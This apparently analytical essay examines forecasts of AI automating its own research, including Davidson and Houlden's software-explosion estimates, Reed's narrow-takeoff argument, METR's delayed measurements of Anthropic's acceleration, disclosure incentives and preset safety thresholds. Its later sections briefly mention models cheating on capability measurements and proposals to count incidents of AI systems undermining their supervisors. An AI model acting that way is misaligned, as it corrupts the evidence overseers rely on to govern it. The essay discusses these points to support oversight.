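Researchers estimate elasticities from small changes near present conditions, but a takeoff would multiply research labour hundreds of times. To extend an estimate that far, a forecaster needs to assume that the elasticities stay roughly constant and that AI labour acts on the stock of algorithms in the same way as human labour did. Cunningham and colleagues openly make the second assumption so that they can use historical data on people to calibrate what AI will do. They do not make the first, and they note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which is evidence of change within the observed range.

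Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* shows how much an extrapolation can depend on judgement. They start with a measured value for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Step | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add gains made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for experimental compute that no longer grows | 3 |
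| Allow for hardware that no longer grows in scale | 1.7 |
| Assume that returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

The fifth row is based on a comparison of published figures. OpenAI, holding the required ability fixed, estimated that the efficiency of image classifiers doubled every 16 months, while Epoch estimated that it doubled every nine. Most of the other rows are informed guesswork. If only the third row were left out, the final figure would be about 0.8, and software progress would slow down after automation instead of speeding up.

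Data on present systems also do not settle how much full automation would initially speed up software progress. Researchers' direct estimates implied that progress would be about 10 times as fast, and their estimates of separate sources of gain implied 28 times. A third method started from researchers who thought that a tenth of the compute would slow them by 40%, and it gave 21. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8, to be conservative and because weaker AI systems may have used up some of the easy gains by then. That choice is sensible, but all four estimates describe a situation that none of the respondents has been in.

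A thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland considers an AI company with 30 times fewer researchers than today, each thinking 30 times more slowly. If its progress would be very slow, perhaps 900 times more labour than today would make progress very fast. One advantage of this approach is that people have some experience of understaffed teams, but slowing down and speeding up need not be symmetrical. In the substitution formula with equal weights on labour and compute, a ρ of 0 gives a factor of 30 either way. With a ρ of −0.4, the tiny company would be about 190 times slower, while the company with 900 times the labour would be less than five times faster. Someone who correctly judges how slow the first company would be could therefore badly overestimate how fast the second would be.

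Defenders of extrapolation can rightly answer that labour will pass through tenfold and hundredfold increases before it reaches 900-fold, and that each stage will supply data further from today's conditions. A company that is multiplying its use of agents could therefore log, at each tenfold increase, how fast algorithms improve and how many chips its experiments use. If progress per chip levels off after the first tenfold increase, the ceiling is low and the 900-fold forecast fails early. If it keeps rising, the last step to 900-fold is still an extrapolation, but a much shorter one.

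### How far software can improve on fixed hardware

A software explosion ends when better algorithms can no longer get more out of the same chips. Nobody has a theory that gives this limit, so Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, the one system known to have reached expert research ability, and ask how much computing it needed.

They assume that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will need 10^28, which is 10,000 times as many. Allowing for error in both figures, they estimate that this AI will need 100 to 1,000,000 times as many operations as a human lifetime of learning.

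Human learning is not the limit either, so they list ways to improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
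| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, and reach a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first automated researcher.

The first row matters most and is the least certain. It applies a rule for training language models, which is to use about 20 words or word fragments per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, assuming one a second, so by that rule it is drastically undertrained. Davidson and Houlden concede that the best ratio for brains might be completely different.

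The main objection to the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is that no measured gain comes close to it. Reportedly, the training efficiency of models like GPT-2 rose about a hundredfold in three years, and Epoch found no gain much larger than that over any period. The bottom of the range is a millionfold gain, more than a thousand times the total 700-fold gain since 2019.

Davidson and Houlden reply that the record and their range concern different things. The record tracks how little compute can reproduce an old ability, and reductions of this kind may be near their limit, because nobody will train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce one word. Their range concerns how much more ability a fixed amount of compute can produce. The distinction is fair, but it means that the best long series of data cannot check their range.

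A less obvious weakness is that the first three rows, which supply between half and three fifths of the multiplied gain counted in factors of ten, are about data. If good data has to come from outside the data centre, much of this potential gain is unavailable to a company that improves only its software.

If somebody trained a model to expert level in a demanding field with fewer than 10^24 operations, software would have surpassed the efficiency of human learning, and the first part of the range would be a measurement instead of a guess. The distance from there to the true limit would still be unknown. Repeated contests to reach the highest ability with a fixed compute budget would be more useful than more contests to reach a fixed target faster.

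### Smarter researchers or more of them

Most models of takeoff count research labour in copies of an AI system. Davidson and Houlden say software has doubled when an improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition requires an estimate of how many extra copies would speed up research as much as a given improvement in each copy's ability.

If training efficiency doubles, a company can train a more capable model, and small machine-learning experiments suggest that the extra ability is worth about 1.2 doublings in the number of copies of the model. The better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run a model of that size, which adds half a doubling, for a total of 1.7. Studies of how much productivity varies between people give 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden use 2.

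Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 15% to 30% more researchers per index point, which gives a second estimate. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so it is worth two to four times as many researchers, or one to two doublings. That is close to Davidson and Houlden's range of 1.2 to 2 before they add the half. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because Cunningham and colleagues had to divide one study's result by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models. They also say that the returns to intelligence and the differences between human and AI researchers are poorly understood.

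The trade-off between the quality and quantity of researchers could be very different once AI surpasses people. AI 2027 estimated that AI as good as the best human programmers would speed up progress 5-fold, and that AI as good as the best human researchers would speed it up 417-fold. Davidson and Houlden's automated researchers match the second kind in number and speed but have only average human ability. On that view, quality accounts for nearly all the difference between a moderate and an extreme acceleration.

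Greenblatt measures quality by rank within a profession, where going from the thousandth-best person in a field to the hundredth-best is one factor of ten. He guesses that a millionfold rise in effective compute would give 1,000 times as many copies, each four times as fast, and also an improvement of eight factors of ten in rank. Davidson and Houlden take the median technical employee of a leading AI company to be about the thousandth best in the world, three factors of ten below the best. The improvement in rank would then be nearly three times as large as the gap between those two people. The scale has no examples beyond the best person, and survey answers about talented colleagues can't supply any.

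More copies can still matter a lot. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate training efficiency, which makes models more capable, from inference efficiency, which lets a company run more of them on the same chips. This creates a second loop, in which AI improves inference efficiency and the additional copies do more research. We can estimate the combined strength of the two loops by using their 2026 estimate of 0.56 for the main loop, assuming that smarter models help both kinds of research equally, and setting β to 1. If 1% more running capacity adds 0.1% to both kinds of research, the combined strength is 0.62. It reaches the threshold of 1 if the same increase in capacity adds 0.44%.

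In METR's speedrun experiment, agents soon gained little from extra spending, which suggests that their response to spending is low. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if this response fell to zero, the cost of running AI could keep falling faster and faster without benefiting training research. Newer models have kept improving for longer in other versions of the speedrun, so the response may not stay low.

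Much of this can be measured now. A laboratory could give the same research problems and the same budget to a few long runs of its newest model and to many runs of the previous one, and measure how many copies of the old model it takes to match one of the new. Repeating the test for each generation would show whether model quality is becoming more or less valuable relative to the number of copies. It would also show whether some problems cannot be solved by any number of weaker copies. If so, no exchange rate exists for those problems, and takeoff models that count copies are wrong in principle.

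### Narrow and broad ability

Cunningham and colleagues model the possibility of a narrow acceleration with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps find better algorithms and feeds back into research, while broad capability produces economic value without this feedback.

For broad capability to accelerate too, the effect of better algorithms on it must not fade too fast. Suppose the loop is past its threshold, with each 1% gain in efficiency raising the growth rate of efficiency by 0.1%, but that each gain also lowers the response of broad capability to efficiency by 0.2%. Broad capability then grows more slowly with every gain, even though algorithms improve ever faster. According to the paper, an acceleration confined to easily checked work, such as software, games and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Its reasoning is that computers already beat people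 at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so AI could surpass researchers at such tasks before it has the data it needs for other practical work.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a stronger case for the same split. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed starts from the premise that AI systems get good at what they can practise. He points out that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while losing at noughts and crosses. Companies build practice environments one at a time, and by one supplier's account each takes an engineer about a week to build and fixes one observed failure.

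His next premise is that practice material does not exist for most valuable work. The internet holds a great deal of writing about running a company but hardly any record of the steps involved. Code is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed guesses that if there had never been an internet, people would have had to put in tens of billions of hours to make up for its absence in teaching AI to code. He argues that most occupations are in that position.

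He then considers the obvious replies. Algorithms that learn from far fewer examples don't help if there are no relevant examples. Simulated practice requires a way to tell success from failure, and automatic graders are poor substitutes for the real judge. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that such graders accept. For markets, he adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that what customers want becomes known only when they choose. A simulator therefore has nothing to copy until the product is on sale.

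The last reply is continual learning, in which an AI keeps learning while it works. Automated researchers wouldn't need to know every occupation if they could invent a method for learning one quickly. Cunningham and colleagues also treat this as the main route for spillover. They imagine that a narrow system, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers a very efficient way to learn during use, which turns narrow progress into broad progress. Reed doubts that automated researchers confined to a data centre could tell a good learning method from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on.

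Reed's argument is weaker here than elsewhere. A company can test a learning method on fields for which it holds records by hiding those records during development and measuring how fast the model learns each field. The method might then work in fields without records. Reed would say that success in the hidden fields proves little about the others, and he may be right, but experiments can probe whether the method transfers. His argument also addresses a data centre cut off from the economy, whereas AI companies already sell to millions of people. If narrow progress raises their revenue, it pays for the wider deployment that he says is necessary. If his premises hold, he mostly shows that the broad part of a takeoff moves at the speed of deployment.

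Existing data favour the split but do not show how long it will last. Epoch AI found a speed-up in programming and mathematics that was absent from WeirdML V2. However, WeirdML V2 is also a programming test, so it does not measure progress in law or management.

A company could run a much better test by leaving one occupation out of all the practice it gives a model and having experts in that occupation judge the model's work. If scores in that occupation rose from one generation to the next about as fast as scores in the trained fields, that would be spillover, and broad forecasts could use the narrow trend. If they hardly rose, Reed's first premise would have strong support. The test can't show what a much more capable system would do, but it would give a measured rate of transfer in place of an argument about how learning works.

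### Which history to start from

Where there are no data, forecasters extrapolate from the past, and their forecasts depend a good deal on which past cases they choose. Davidson and Houlden compare their own forecast with several others. Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and thought an intelligence explosion might last "months or years, or days or seconds". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden base their forecast on recent machine learning, and it falls between these others.

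Even within software, the starting estimate of *r* matters. Davidson and Houlden's overall adjustment lowered *r* from 1.4 to 1.2, and the next table applies the same adjustment to the other estimates that Erdil and colleagues published. The results are rough because some of the adjustments were meant for neural networks.

| History used as the starting point | Estimated *r* | *r* after the same adjustment |
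|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Someone who thinks AI research most resembles chess programming expects progress to slow down once AI takes over the research, while someone who thinks it resembles work on logic solvers expects progress to accelerate explosively. Computer vision is the natural comparison because it uses the same kind of neural network as language models and has the best data of the closely related fields. But choosing it still relies on a judgment of resemblance, which nobody has a way to measure.

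Davidson and Houlden also rely on an analogy in the last step of their calculation. Returns are worse in most industries than in software, so they assume that software will become more like the average field. Their *r* starts at 1.7 and falls by 0.17 with each factor of ten, reaching zero after ten of them. Returns might instead collapse long before software reaches its limit, or hold up until it is almost there.

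Forecasters should give weights to several historical analogies and change the weights as evidence comes in, but this only works if the analogies lead to different predictions about the present. Analogies to human evolution and the growth of farming do not lead to any predictions about next year's algorithms that conflict with those from a rival analogy.

The claim about declining returns does make such a prediction, and researchers could test it without a fully automated laboratory. They could re-estimate *r* for the same field every few years, with the same method, and see whether it falls by 0.17 for each tenfold gain in efficiency. The most precise existing estimate, for chess, has a standard error of 0.15, so the fall from one tenfold gain would be too small to detect reliably. Three tenfold gains would lower *r* by about 0.5, which two estimates of that precision could probably detect.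 At the pace Davidson and Houlden quote for pretraining, a tenfold gain takes about two years, so the test would take about six.

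## Whether the evidence can arrive in time and be checked

A six-year test of declining returns would finish too late to help anyone who expects AI to take over its own research in 2027. Other quantities take less time to measure, but the results may still come after people have had to decide what to do, or in a form that outsiders can't check.

### Thirteen months

METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, and it published the finding on 5 November 2026, about 13 months later. It began its assessment about ten months after the speedup, investigated for 11 weeks, and published the report a week later. The table shows how far AI would advance during a 13-month delay, counted in months of progress at the old pace.

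| New pace, compared with the old | Progress during the delay | Progress missed by someone who assumes the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 26 months | 13 months |
| 5 times | 65 months | 52 months |
| 10 times | 130 months | 117 months |

At the doubled pace that METR reported, the public was about a year of progress behind by the time an outside group had checked the answer. At ten times the old pace, it would have been nearly ten years behind. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had said it was moving at least 1.5 times as fast, so readers of its system cards already had a strong hint.

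Part of any such delay is statistical, and that part shrinks as the change gets bigger. Suppose scores used to rise 10 points a year, and analysts trust a change only when scores are six points above the old trend. If the pace doubles, scores take about seven months to get that far above the trend. If it rises tenfold, they take 24 days, but in that time they rise as much as they used to in eight months.

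The other parts of the delay do not shrink. During an 11-week investigation, AI advances as much as it used to in about five months if the pace has doubled, and in about 25 months if the pace has risen tenfold. Analysts also have to wait for a new model before they can score it, and Anthropic's last three unreleased models finished training a month or two apart.

Reviews of company reports have the same problem. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its findings on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview in April, and METR's review came out in May. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR's review of that report came out 16 weeks after that date.

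### Who holds the data

Outsiders can test public models and count public discoveries. In August, for example, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush wrote a note for METR on whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But a discovery becomes public only after someone has checked it and chosen to announce it, and the strongest models may stay private for months. A few companies hold nearly all the information that would explain a change of pace.

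METR noted in July that the companies had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months and could release much more. Cunningham and colleagues drew up a wish list of figures they think companies could feasibly share. The table lists the main ones, the disputes they bear on, and likely reasons for keeping them private.

| Figure | What it would help settle | Why a company might withhold it |
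|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | How fast algorithms improve, and so whether *r* is above or below 1 | It shows rivals how large and expensive the training runs were |
| Shares of research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI | Whether chips limit research, and how much weight each input has | It shows where the company expects its next gains |
| Compute spent on running AI for research | How strongly better models feed back into research | It shows how much capacity the company keeps from paying customers |
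| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Whether people are still needed to choose ideas | It may reveal the advances, and a high share could alarm regulators |
| Randomised trials of a new model against last year's | How much research effort rises with each gain in capability | It slows some teams down, and the result could show that the company has crossed a safety threshold |

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the grounds that the details could speed up its rivals. This is a serious reason, because someone who fears a fast takeoff should not want every company to learn the quickest route to one.

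However, the takeoff equations mostly use growth rates and shares, which reveal less than totals do. To estimate *r*, an analyst needs to know how many times larger training compute became in a year, and a company could publish that number without saying how much compute it used. It could also publish the share of its research spending that goes on running AI without giving the total. But even a share can help a rival, since a sudden rise in the share spent on data would suggest that data was producing good results. A company could publish its figures a year late to protect its secrets, but if progress had doubled in speed, those figures would be out of date by two years of progress at the old pace.

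Researchers who study the automation of AI research have also proposed tracking how AI researchers divide their time. If the hours they spend choosing and judging experiments stay the same while other work disappears, human judgement is becoming the bottleneck. Staff may dislike being timed, and managers may not want rivals to know which jobs AI has taken over. Another proposal is to count the incidents in which AI systems undermine the people or tools that supervise them. The count would help show whether the other measurements can be trusted when AI systems help to produce them, though it doesn't measure speed itself. Companies have legal and commercial reasons not to publish it.

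Researchers could also compare the pace of safety research with that of capabilities research, since AI might speed up one far more than the other. Such a gap would matter less for how long a takeoff lasts than for whether people could manage a short one.

### Incentives in both directions

A company that sells shares on the promise of self-improving AI has a reason to report a strong feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to "close the loop" and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. High uplift figures also attract staff and customers.

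The same company also has reasons to report a low figure. A high one can bring regulation and can commit the company to expensive precautions under its own rules. The August risk report shows that a small adjustment could be enough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that this was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

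These sentences may all be accurate, but the public version would lead a reader to think the company was safely below the line, and the private version that it was about to cross it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

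Companies do not always slant their figures. When Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code, it warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". American securities law also discourages companies from overstating or understating their claims in a prospectus, because it makes them liable for misleading investors. That may be part of why the clearest statement about Anthropic's threshold appeared in a share filing.

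Outside access corrects some distortions well. METR could compare the public and private versions of a report, include models that nobody outside had seen, and tell readers when evidence was missing. The updated review of the February report accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Permanent access would also avoid most of the ten months that passed before the 2026 assessment began, which is probably the largest time saving available.

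Even evaluators who see everything have to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, because no internal record contains that number. If only one evaluator has access, the public has to rely on that evaluator's judgement. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the redacted material and try to keep it from competitors.

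### Thresholds set in advance

Companies can reduce the room for argument by saying beforehand what result would make them act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this for AI research, in different ways.

Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. The framework calls the second test a lagging indicator. If "several" means four, then by the time a model meets that test, the company has made as much progress in four months as it would have made in 20 at its 2024 pace.

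Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* says the policy applies when the company observes or anticipates a doubling of the pace, so it can act before the data are complete. The measures include wider monitoring of what the models do, stronger computer infrastructure and more testing for vulnerabilities. 80,000 Hours describes the required security as enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

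Within about a week in November 2026, Anthropic gave three accounts of where it stood. On 2 November it told investors that it might soon reach the threshold at which AI significantly accelerates R&D, but that it had not found any current model that crossed it. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the filing also said the company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. It had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later models without real human oversight.

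On 9 November the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November a second amended filing said that Anthropic had met it, based on the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. Readers still need to know which assessment the precautions depend on.

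The main dispute is over when Anthropic crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed, so METR's disagreement did not oblige it to do anything. Anthropic made its formal determination five days after METR published, though it had already told investors to expect it.

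A company that uses a threshold of 2 also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. METR's figure of 1.9 for the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a log scale, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 40%. A company that acts only when that chance is above 50% would therefore have waited. With uncertainty of the same size, a company that acts at a 10% chance would have acted once the estimate reached about 1.6. The 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card was already above that. The choice between 10% and 50% depends on how bad it would be to act too late. More precise data would make that judgement less important but could not replace it.

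In November Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment with human values. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and set up restricted computing clusters. It said no incident had prompted the delay. The threshold's role in the delay is unclear, but crossing it requires this kind of work.

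Both companies wrote their own thresholds, can revise them and decide when they apply. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation that would change this. As Mathur describes them, they include mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and regulators with the power to block internal training as well as releases. The proposal would help measurement most if evaluators at every company used the same method, because Anthropic's figures could then be compared with its rivals'.

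### Deciding before the data exist

Some people think it is a mistake to wait for measurements, because by the time they clearly show a fast takeoff, it will be too late to prepare. Suppose the speed-up at a company rises by 0.1 every month, results take three months to reach the people who decide, and better security takes six months to build. To be ready when the speed-up reaches 2, the company must start work when it is 1.4. The latest figure the decision-makers have at that point is 1.1. METR's interval in November was more than a point wide, and with that much uncertainty a reading of 1.1 would be indistinguishable from no speed-up. In this example, the company can prepare in time only if it acts on an argument about where the trend is going.

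Measurement may also get harder as the need for it grows. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, partly because of problems that also affect time-horizon measurements, such as tasks running out and models cheating.

Argument alone is a poor guide to action because arguments have supported every answer. Good's reasoning was as persuasive in 1965 as in 2025, and a government that had acted on it in 1965 would have been 60 years early. A company that pauses whenever it hears a plausible argument will also soon fall behind those that don't. Amodei regards six weeks as a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

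How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. Protecting a model from theft is worthwhile whether takeoff is slow or fast, so even a modest chance of acceleration can justify it. A long halt to training is much harder to justify on the same evidence. For decisions between these, the most useful measurements are those that change earliest. A company spends more on running AI researchers months before any resulting improvement reaches a finished model, so the share of its spending that goes to them could warn of an acceleration while benchmark scores still followed the old trend. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in six months was a figure of this kind. It came with no measure of what the extra research achieved, so an outsider could not tell whether an acceleration was approaching or OpenAI was only spending more.
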